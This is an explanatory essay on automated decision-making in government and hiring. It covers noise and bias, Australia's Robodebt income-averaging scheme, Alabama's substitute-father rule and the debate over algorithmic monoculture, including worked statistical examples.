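# Scale, opacity and trust in automated decisions

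## Decisions by people, by written rules and by machines

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or recommends one to an official, using fixed rules or a model learned from data. Governments use such systems to pay benefits, assess taxes and issue traffic fines. Lenders, employers and universities use them to sort applicants. Critics worry that a mistake in the software affects everyone at once, is hard to see, and goes uncorrected because people trust machines. How much these problems are specific to software depends on how people make the same decisions without it.

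Suppose a man who has lost a foot asks the state to pay for a carer, and the agency must decide how many hours a week he gets. An official who decides by judgement visits him, watches him cross the kitchen, asks who does the shopping, and settles on 32 hours. A colleague might have settled on 22. An official who decides by manual fills in a scoring sheet, which gives points for problems such as trouble with washing or with the feet, and uses a table to convert the points into hours. A colleague using the same manual would reach much the same figure. If the sheet fits the man badly, the official can see that and write to her supervisor. With software, an assessor types answers into fixed fields and the program calculates the hours. The program may have no field where the assessor can report that the questions fit the man badly.

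*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes an assessment for a state-provided caregiver that included a question about foot problems. The applicant was an amputee, so the assessor entered that there were none. A scoring rule that treats this answer as a sign of health gives wrong results for a whole class of cases, even when everybody applies it exactly as written. The same question in a paper manual would have had the same flaw.

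### Noise, bias and the two errors in a yes or no

Suppose the law, properly read, entitles the man to 30 hours. Four officials who judge freely would give him 22, 28, 32 and 38. They average 30, so as a group they are neither too generous nor too strict, but his hours depend on which official decides his case. This unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases is called noise. Now suppose a program gives 24 hours to him and to everyone like him. Its decisions have no noise, but each one is six hours too low. An error in the same direction across many cases is called bias.

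Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the relation to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The four officials miss by −8, −2, 2 and 8 hours, so their mean squared error is 34, all from noise. The program's is 36, all from bias, so the two are about equally bad by this measure. Four officials with a decent manual, who give 25, 27, 27 and 29 hours, have a mean squared error of only 11, with 9 from a bias of three hours and 2 from the remaining noise. But the measure leaves out who bears the error. A claimant who got 22 hours from one official might do better with another, while a claimant who applied to the program a second time would get 24 hours again.

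Nobody can detect noise from a single file, which is partly why organisations overlook it. Organisations can measure it with a noise audit, in which several people who do the same job judge the same case separately. The auditor measures how far their answers spread and doesn't need to know the correct one. In the insurance case that Kahneman and Nesterak discussed, executives expected underwriters to vary by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was about 55 percent. Written rules can reduce noise without a computer. Kahneman said that the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborns, removes nearly all the noise between doctors. He also pointed to sentencing guidelines for American judges. After the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its earlier level, and the judges were happier.

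A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. Say an agency screens 1,000 claims for fraud, and 50 of them are fraudulent. Its program flags 90 claims, of which 40 are fraudulent. The 50 honest claimants it flags are false positives, and the 10 fraudulent claims it misses are false negatives. The share of correct decisions can mislead. The program is right about 940 claims, but more than half of the people it flags are honest, and a program that flagged nobody would be right about 950.

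Overall accuracy can therefore mislead, so developers often report AUC instead. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case of the kind it should find than to a random case of the other kind. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put a typical deployed model between 0.7 and 0.8, and give the screening of child abuse reports as an example. At that level, false positives and false negatives both remain common. A false positive can lead an agency to take a child from a safe home, and a false negative can lead it to leave a child in a dangerous one.

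### Three kinds of automation

"Automation" covers three rather different jobs, which the same chapter separates by where the rule comes from.

The simplest form of automation turns a rule that people have already written, such as a benefits regulation, into code, without machine learning. The advantage is that the program applies the rule the same way each time. But programmers can mistranslate the regulation, and the program can have bugs. The regulation is also often vague, so a programmer has to choose a meaning, which amounts to making policy without the authority to do so. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that the procedural protections of the last century cannot repair the resulting gaps in accountability.

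In 2004 Colorado launched a single computer system for all its public benefits. NCLEJ, a legal advocacy group involved in the lawsuit that followed, says the launch came too early. Massive delays and lost benefits led to a court order that same year. The system was still causing trouble in 2023, when states resumed removing people from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, after a pause during the pandemic. Many people in Colorado lost their cover because the system failed to recognise documents they had already submitted, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025).

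The second kind suits decisions that people make intuitively, with no written rule to code. A developer collects their past decisions and fits a model that predicts what they would decide in a new case. Essay-grading software, for example, learns from grades that teachers gave, and it can even out the differences between strict and lenient teachers. But it also reproduces any prejudice in those grades and makes it seem objective. The software may also match the teachers' grades for the wrong reasons. Good essays tend to contain sophisticated words, so a model can predict grades quite well by rewarding vocabulary, without checking whether the argument is coherent.

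In the third kind, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimisation, the developer starts from an outcome. A lender, for example, picks repayment as the target, fits a model to the records of past borrowers, and lends to applicants who are predicted to repay. Only the making of the rule has to be automated; a clerk could apply the finished rule by hand. One advantage is that somebody has to state a target, whereas people who write rules by discussion often leave their aims unclear. The chapter cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance, where authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities seldom stated their reasons.

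The target of a prediction is rarely the decision-maker's whole goal. A university that admits applicants by predicted grades will favour those who choose easy courses and ignore everything else it wanted from a student body. A pattern in old records may also fail to hold for the next group of applicants. Even a stable pattern can be wrong about a particular person. Red sports cars have more accidents, so an excellent driver who owns one pays a higher premium. A human underwriter with a rate book would charge that driver the same. Some outcomes, such as a crime committed on the spur of the moment, may not be predictable from any data.

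How faults can be detected depends on the kind of automation. An auditor can compare coded rules with the regulation they implement. For a model that imitates officials, the only standard may be their past decisions, which are themselves in doubt. A predictive model can forecast its target accurately and still lead to bad decisions.

### Where discretion goes

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose within the rules, or to choose which rules to apply. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that the daily choices of police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers together effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. More rules don't necessarily reduce this discretion. In most American welfare departments, the regulations were so long and changed so often that workers could only enforce them selectively. Officials with huge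 caseloads also cannot treat people as individuals, so they fall back on routines and, at worst, on favouritism and stereotypes. Lipsky still thought some discretion was unavoidable, because many situations are too complicated for a programmed format and because people want compassion from public agencies as well as impartiality.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed officials' discretion at two Dutch agencies. In the old student grants office, officials knew most of their applicants. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Women could get smaller grants than men, on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. The office introduced computers from the mid-1960s, and each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the steps before it. By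 the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer made and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly, in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate and the driver got a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

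Discretion remained, but it moved to the system designers. They decided what vague terms meant, which data to use and how to link one agency's records to another's. Their decisions applied to every applicant at once, and they never met any of them. The designers of the student grants system, for example, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court did not accept.

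Computers have since taken over more of these decisions. In a follow-up paper, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported that a computer made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The gains they report are faster decisions, less paperwork, and benefit decisions free of clerks' personal prejudices. They also discuss research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff were still free to interpret what they handled, and that their discretion had become hidden more than it had moved elsewhere. All of these findings concern large agencies that process routine cases, so they apply less easily to teaching or nursing.

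### Comparing whole processes

Arguments about automation often compare a program with one fallible person. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for one version, in which machines will decide better because people are biased, slow and inconsistent. They reply that human and machine decisions differ too much to be ranked this way, because machines shift decisions towards what is easy to count and leave out qualitative detail and moral judgement.

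Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison for another reason. Institutions, rather than individuals acting alone, usually decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. They have formal rules, several officials, a duty to give reasons and some way to challenge decisions because individual minds are hard to read and prone to error. So the reply that "humans are black boxes too" doesn't excuse software from giving reasons. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, use the institutional view to defend automation. They argue that legislatures, courts and agencies already run on human algorithms, which suffer from groupthink and are far from transparent. They also argue that officials should ask case by case whether human or machine algorithms work better.

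Both arguments point to comparing whole processes, which seems right. A bureaucracy with a manual already applies rules at scale. If every office in the state uses the same paper scoring sheet for home care, its flaw affects every amputee who applies. Automated processes also involve many people. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes algorithmic decision support as a chain of human choices about whether to build a system, what data to use and what to do with the output. In Colorado, county workers might have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application and copy data by hand from one screen to another (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million over errors in food assistance. Errors in such a process would be hard to divide neatly into human and software errors.

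### The argument in four premises

The worry about automated decisions comes down to this argument:

1. Automation spreads a flawed rule further.
2. The reasons for an automated decision are harder to see.
3. People trust an automated decision more readily.
4. So its errors last longer, and grow.

Each premise is disputed. Speed supports the first, since an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, as Meyer notes, while a person needs several minutes for one. But a flawed manual also repeats its error across the many decisions officials make by following it. Software removes the chance that an official will quietly bend the rule, but the Dutch grants officers bent their rules against women as well as in favour of deserving applicants.

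Zouridis and his co-authors found that the decision rules in the Dutch tax and child benefit systems were virtually untraceable, even for IT experts, because the software had been added to over many years. Automated decisions can also be opaque because the rules are secret or mathematically complex. Sunstein and co-authors (2019) nonetheless argue that, with appropriate requirements in place, algorithmic decisions can be easier to examine for evidence of discrimination than human ones.

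The evidence on trust is mixed. Meyer cites some experiments that found algorithm aversion, in which people give an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good advice from a person, and others that found a preference for the algorithm. He also cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system in only 34.2 percent of the events where they could have. Yet people may follow a system they don't much like. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence or to miss what a system failed to flag, could leave an error uncorrected even then.

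The fourth premise does not follow from the other three alone. A flaw that affects thousands of files produces the same error in each, which might make it easier to notice, and one change to the code corrects every later decision. Past decisions can be harder to correct. In the Dutch systems, staff sometimes could not delete the data from a decision that the agency had withdrawn, and could only attach a note saying the data were inaccurate. For errors to grow as well as last, the system also needs a feedback loop, in which its decisions shape the data that guide its later ones.

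## Why a flawed rule reaches further when it is automated

The best-known version of the first premise comes from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which judges how harmful a model is by its opacity, damage and scale. Scale matters because a loan officer's bad hunch about borrowers hurts that officer's customers, while the same hunch in a bank's scoring model hurts everyone who applies. O'Neil also worries about models that spread between organisations, but a flawed rule can affect many people within a single agency.

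Robodebt is probably the best-documented case. The Australian government used this scheme between July 2015 and November 2019 to pursue welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in 2023, and the courts were still dealing with the consequences in 2026.

### The averaging rule

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the benefits agency, and the agency adjusted each payment. The tax office recorded only the total each employer had paid a person over some period. Employers did not have to state that period more precisely than the financial year.

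In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy described how Robodebt compared the two records. The software divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights under review and checked the result against what the person had reported for each one. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the software sent the person a letter with a request to confirm or update the figures. If no adequate answer arrived by the deadline, the software treated the average as the person's actual earnings in every fortnight and calculated a debt from it.

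A student lives on benefits from July to December, graduates, and starts a job in January at A$2,000 a fortnight. The Australian financial year runs from July to June, so she earns A$26,000 that year, all of it in the second half. If her employer reports that income as covering the whole year, averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

| Half of the financial year | Real earnings per fortnight | Earnings the software assumed |
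|---|---|---|
| July to December, on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| January to June, in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |

A simple hypothetical benefit illustrates how this becomes a debt. It pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The student was entitled to the full A$500 while she had no work. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Robodebt also added a 10 percent penalty, which brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

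The mistake doesn't even out over the year. The software underestimates her income from January onwards, but she claimed no benefits then, so there is nothing to credit to her. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits have casual or part-time work. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

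This is an example of the shift towards easily counted facts that Solove and Matsumi describe. A computer can easily match a yearly total, but the total leaves out when the student worked, and the student's entitlement depended on that.

### What the software changed

Neither averaging nor data matching was new. Compliance officers had long used averages in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was right. They had also compared the agency's records with the tax office's, but a mismatch only started an investigation. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more specific payment information. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of the Commission's report, reports about 20,000 of these reviews a year. The agency chose the files with the largest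 discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment.

When every review takes an officer's time, an agency has to choose which cases to pursue. With software, an extra case takes almost no staff time, so even a weak one becomes worth pursuing. The government planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers reviewing 20,000 a year would have needed about 43 years. From September 2016 the agency sent out 20,000 letters a week, enough to cover all the discrepancies in about 43 weeks.

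Lower cost probably made the average case worse as well. A discrepancy was not necessarily an overpayment, but the planners assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, and the Commission thought that those reviews had probably recovered most of the money. Checking more files therefore caught more people who owed little or nothing, and it was these people whom the rule harmed, though it was harmless for steady earners.

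The agency could take on the extra cases at little expense because it had shifted the work of establishing the facts to the recipients. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The agency also saved less than expected, because the online system worked so badly that the agency had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

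Stored data also let the agency apply a new procedure to old years. Recovery reached back to 2010–11, long before anyone told recipients they might need to account for those earnings again. Officials can reopen paper files too, but someone has to fetch and read each one. Parliament also made it easier to pursue old debts in 2016, when it repealed a six-year limit on proceedings to recover them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit.

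The averaging rule was more dangerous in old cases, because the agency applied it whenever a person failed to respond. The agency wrote to former recipients at whatever postal address or online account it still had for them. In 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

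An officer could have found out by phone in a minute that the student started work in January. Before July 2016, a compliance officer contacted the recipient about a potential overpayment and stayed involved throughout, according to *Handling of personal information*, a document from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC. Under Robodebt, the agency deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online, and it told officers to send callers to the website.

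Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that algorithms cannot adapt to new or marginal cases because they follow rules fixed in advance. This describes Robodebt's coded rule well, but it may be less true of newer models that read a whole file and can pick up details not requested on any form. But irregular earners were not marginal cases among people on benefits. The officers' main contribution had been to find out the facts, and they would have had to do that in a large share of cases.

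Keeping officials in the process wouldn't have been enough by itself. In 2015, before the online system existed, the agency ran a manual version of the scheme, which its successor, Services Australia, lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". Staff handled those cases, but they applied the same flawed rule, relying on the tax office's figures when a recipient didn't answer. Full automation expanded its use from a limited release covering about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week.

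### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff there added that it could produce wrong debts. But the proposal that officials prepared for Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the agency would not change how it assessed income. Ministers expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from the scheme.

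Within three months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting on people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. One report was about a young man's suicide. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and explained what was wrong with averaging. In the Commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it in the media instead.

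The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the system in early 2017 and concluded that its rules followed the law. Officials cited this conclusion against every critic. Yet by 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia noted in 2021. The agency fixed the individual cases but kept the rule. It didn't appeal the decisions, though an appeal would have put the question before a court. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few outsiders knew about them.

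In August 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finalise the draft, and nobody acted on it. In November 2019 the government announced an end to debts based solely on averaging, but only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had told it in September that averages alone could not establish a debt.

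Deception caused some of the delay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It judged that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. Software doesn't explain their conduct, but it made each month of delay more harmful, because at the rate of late 2016 a month meant more than 80,000 further letters.

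The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Beach gave these totals in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the debts. A class action then led to a settlement of A$112 million, which the court approved in 2021.

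That settlement did not last because the Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. The documents supported a new claim that public officers had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, and the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

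One letter and a missed deadline were enough to create a debt, but compensation requires someone to consider the person's circumstances. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of their losses for individual assessment. The settlement sets aside up to A$60 million for administration, and the court heard that individual payments might continue until July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

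### The same average, a different spread

Robodebt shows what happens once a flawed rule is in the software. But an agency deciding whether to automate doesn't yet know whether its rule will have a flaw, and officials misread rules too.

Suppose 1,000 officials decide 100 cases each. Each official has a 5 percent chance of misreading the rule, and one who misreads it gets all 100 cases wrong. Now suppose a single system decides all 100,000 cases, with the same 5 percent chance that its programmers misread the rule. The expected number of wrong decisions is 5,000 either way, but the officials will usually make between 3,500 and 6,500, while the system will make either none or 100,000.

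The standard deviation measures this spread. To calculate it, count each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. If a decision has probability $p$ of being wrong, its variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance of the total is the sum of these $n$ variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different decisions. There are $n(n-1)$ such pairs, and their average covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$, where $r$ is the average correlation between errors. Together this gives

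$$\text{Var} = n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

With $n = 100{,}000$ and $p = 0.05$, the part before the bracket is 4,750. If the errors were independent, $r$ would be 0 and the standard deviation would be the square root of 4,750, about 69. For the system, $r$ is 1 because all its decisions are right or wrong together, and the standard deviation is about 21,800.

The officials fall in between. Two decisions by the same official are perfectly correlated, while decisions by different officials are unrelated. Each decision shares its official with 99 of the other 99,999, so $r$ is 99/99,999, or just under 0.001. The bracket then equals 100, and the standard deviation is about 690.

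This comparison favours the officials because it assumes they misread the rule independently. People who learned it from the same manual or the same trainer tend to misread it in the same way. If that raises $r$ to only 0.1, the standard deviation grows tenfold, to about 6,900. At 0.25 it is about 10,900, half that of the system. If the manual itself is wrong and all the officials follow it, $r$ is 1 and their standard deviation equals the system's.

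The spread matters even when the average is the same, mainly because an agency and its tribunals can plan for about 5,000 wrong decisions, whereas 100,000 at once would overwhelm them. A large enough failure can also ruin people faster than anyone can compensate them. But someone could reasonably prefer the automated system because it wrongs nobody 95 times out of 100, while the officials wrong about 5,000 people nearly every time.

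With a single system, testers also have only one thing to check. If careful checks cut the chance of a flaw from 5 percent to 1 percent, the expected number of wrong decisions falls to 1,000, and retraining 1,000 officials to the same standard would surely cost more. The spread would still be about 9,950, so the system would be much safer on average but could still cause a disaster. These gains depend on somebody doing the checks. The Australian agency launched its online system without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens on the people who would have to use them. Its flaw was not a matter of chance, as in the example, because the lawyers had pointed to it in 2014.

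### The cost of noise

The officials' scattered errors add up to a predictable total, but they do not cancel out for the people who suffer them, as Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021). An insurer that quotes one customer too much loses the sale, and if it quotes the next too little, it loses money on the policy. Both mistakes cost the company money even if its average quote is exactly right. An executive at the insurer Kahneman and his colleagues studied estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

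In a 1981 noise audit of American sentencing, researchers gave 208 federal judges the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three of them. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by about 3.8 years on the same case. A defendant's sentence therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case, on top of any bias the judges share. A coded rule would remove that variation at once by treating every case the same way, which is also how Robodebt's error spread.

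Scale also multiplies gains in accuracy. Sunstein, reviewing studies that compared formulas with clinicians, reports that in the median study the formulas were right 73 percent of the time and the clinicians 68 percent. That is a modest improvement for any one patient, but over 100,000 decisions it means 5,000 fewer errors, as many as the officials in the example make in total.

An algorithm that does better than people on average can still do worse than the best of them. In research on bail that Sunstein discusses, an algorithm outperformed 90 percent of judges, but the top 10 percent outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information about defendants that it lacked. A court that applied the algorithm to every case would make better decisions overall but lose the benefit of what those judges knew. None of this evidence justifies Robodebt, which automated a legal calculation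 and got it wrong, but it does count against any general claim that officials' judgement is safer.

### Mass harm without computers

Bad rules also reached large numbers of people when officials applied them by hand. In 1964 Alabama adopted a "substitute father" regulation for its aid to poor families with children. If a mother had a sexual relationship with an able-bodied man, caseworkers were to treat him as a father to her children and end their aid, whether or not he supported them. The US Supreme Court reported in *King v. Smith* (1968) that under the regulation, the number of children receiving aid in the state fell by about 16,000, or 22 percent, between June 1964 and January 1967.

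The case concerned Mrs Sylvester Smith, who worked for between 16 and 20 dollars a week and had four children at home. A man visited her at weekends. He lived with his wife and their nine children, was not the father of any of the Smith children, and gave them no money. Alabama's regulation, like averaging, replaced a family's actual income with an assumed one. The Court struck it down four years after it took effect.

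The caseworkers' discretion did not protect these families either. State officials disagreed about how often a couple had to have sex for the regulation to apply. One thought at least once a week, another once every three months, and a third once every six months. Alabama's rule was therefore wrong for a whole class of cases and also inconsistently applied, and software would have fixed only the inconsistency.

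The Alabama case also helps show what automation added in Australia. A caseworker can stop a payment quickly, so a rule that simply cuts people off can spread fast without computers. Investigating someone's past earnings takes much longer, and that work had long limited the Australian agency to 20,000 files a year. Both governments saved work by shifting the burden of proof to recipients. A mother in Alabama who wanted her aid back had to find people who would confirm that the relationship was over, and an Australian had to find old payslips. Shifting the burden did not require a computer, but once the Australian agency had done it, software could send the demand for proof to 20,000 people a week.

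## When many organisations use the same model

Only one government used Robodebt's averaging rule, but a vendor can sell a commercial model to many organisations. A person the model misjudges at one organisation may then face the same model at the next. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many organisations algorithmic monoculture, and the use of many different algorithms polyculture. The terms come from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical plants can kill them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who made the same comparison about credit. Lenders' methods of assessing borrowers had converged, and they failed together when the economy changed.

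Sharing a system lets organisations split the cost of building it, and every improvement reaches all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 700 companies, including over 30 percent of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor of hiring tools, HireVue. Vendors can adapt their tools to each client, so companies that share a vendor don't always share a model. But systems from different vendors can be very similar if their developers used the same data, and Bommasani and colleagues count that as monoculture too.

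### The case against monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan defend monoculture against most of the charges. They retell a story from O'Neil's book about Kyle Behm, who applied for one job after another and got none. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

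Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to this kind of exclusion in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), and Creel has developed the objection since. As Hedden and Raghavan present it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. One rejection costs an applicant little if the next employer will assess the application differently.
2. If all employers screen with the same algorithm, an application that fails once fails everywhere, and no recruiter ever reads it.
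3. The people behind those applications lose access to work in general, which is far worse than losing one job.
4. They can reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion, and not merely move it to other people.

Creel and Hellman think it would be wrong for firms using the same model to shut out the same people, even if those people were an arbitrary group rather than members of one race or sex. Creel would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening, so that different applications get through at different firms.

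Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, note that developers reuse each other's training data and models. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components will tend to fail the same people. The harm to a person whom every system fails can be serious, but an organisation that tests only its own system won't find it, because that system may be accurate on average. They set out to test the hypothesis empirically.

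### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani and colleagues use the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it with a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' separate failure rates}}$$

The denominator is the share of people who would fail everywhere if the systems' decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance would produce, and a higher ratio means the same people fail across all the systems more often than chance would produce.

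Suppose three employers each reject 20 percent of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of them, or 8 people. If the employers agree completely, they all reject the same 200 people, and the ratio is 200 ÷ 8 = 25. Most employers reject far more than a fifth of applicants, though, and the ratio behaves differently when they do:

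| Each employer rejects | Rejected by all three, if independent | Rejected by all three, if they agree completely | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% | 25 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 80% | 1.6 |

Complete agreement shuts out an extra 192 people per 1,000 in the top row and 288 in the bottom row, yet the bottom row has a much smaller ratio. The ratio measures overlap, so anyone who wants to know how many people are affected also needs the failure rates.

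Independence is also a demanding standard, because even recruiters who don't use software often agree with each other. They want similar skills and share some prejudices. But they don't agree completely. In research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview, so a Black applicant had better chances at some firms than at others.

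### What happened when models shared data

Bommasani and colleagues ran their tests on standard research datasets and counted wrong predictions as failures. One dataset held 1,000 German credit records. Another came from a US census survey, and the models had to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version of the experiment, the models for these tasks all trained on records of the same people, while in the other, each model trained on different people from the same source.

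Across four types of model, training on the same people's data generally made models more likely to fail the same individuals. There were exceptions, partly because few people are misjudged by every model and their number varies from run to run. Error rates were nearly identical whether or not the models shared training data, so an organisation that checked only accuracy would have seen no difference. Overlap was much greater for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model gets wrong.

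The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers built models to predict from photographs of celebrities who was wearing earrings and who was wearing a necklace. They adapted some of these models from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and trained others from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. Under the hypothesis, the models built on CLIP should have overlapped more, but the ones trained from scratch overlapped most. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid them.

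Among models that shared a foundation model, failures overlapped more when only a simple classifier was trained on top of the unchanged foundation than when the whole model was retrained. This held for both images and text. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92 percent of the model's parameters unchanged gave about the same overlap as full retraining, so the proportion of parameters left unchanged is a poor guide to how much failures will overlap.

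These experiments make it plausible that shared data can concentrate errors on the same people. They don't show how large the effect is in hiring, because the models performed different tasks, such as predicting jobs and insurance, while rival employers make much the same decision about each applicant.

### A fixed number of jobs

Bommasani and colleagues concede that when applicants outnumber jobs, some people will not get one no matter what the algorithms do. Hedden and Raghavan build their defence of monoculture on this point. Suppose firms hire one after another from the same ranking, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The runner-up at the first firm is then at the top of the list for the second. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up jobless whether the firms share one ranking or use different ones.

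In one example, two firms with one job each choose from three candidates, A, B and C. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking, and there are six possible rankings. C goes without a job only in the two that put C last, ABC and BAC. If each ranking is equally likely, C's chance of being left out is one third.

Under polyculture each firm has its own ranking, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. C is left out in two situations:

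- Firm 1 ranks A first, which happens in two rankings, and Firm 2 ranks B above C, which happens in three. That makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first, and Firm 2 ranks A above C. That makes another six.

C is not hired in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one third. Two separate assessments don't make C safer, even though the firms are unlikely to both rank C last, because C can miss out without coming last in either ranking. If Firm 1's ranking is ACB and Firm 2's is BCA, both firms rank C second and neither hires C.

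This seems a decisive answer to anyone who thinks that monoculture creates more unemployment. It is less convincing against Behm's complaint, which was about a particular flaw, because it treats every ranking as equally likely. If the shared algorithm marks down everyone with his condition, they lose out at every firm, whereas if only some firms' algorithms have the flaw, they can still get jobs at the others. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group or other. They add that it is less likely to do so if no algorithm is that biased, since moderately unfavourable rankings from several different algorithms can still combine to leave all of a group's members jobless. They don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic.

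Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that it matters much whether a recruiter reads an application that will fail anyway. Creel says that applicants who are screened out never had a chance, but Hedden and Raghavan compare them to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance of the title when the season began.

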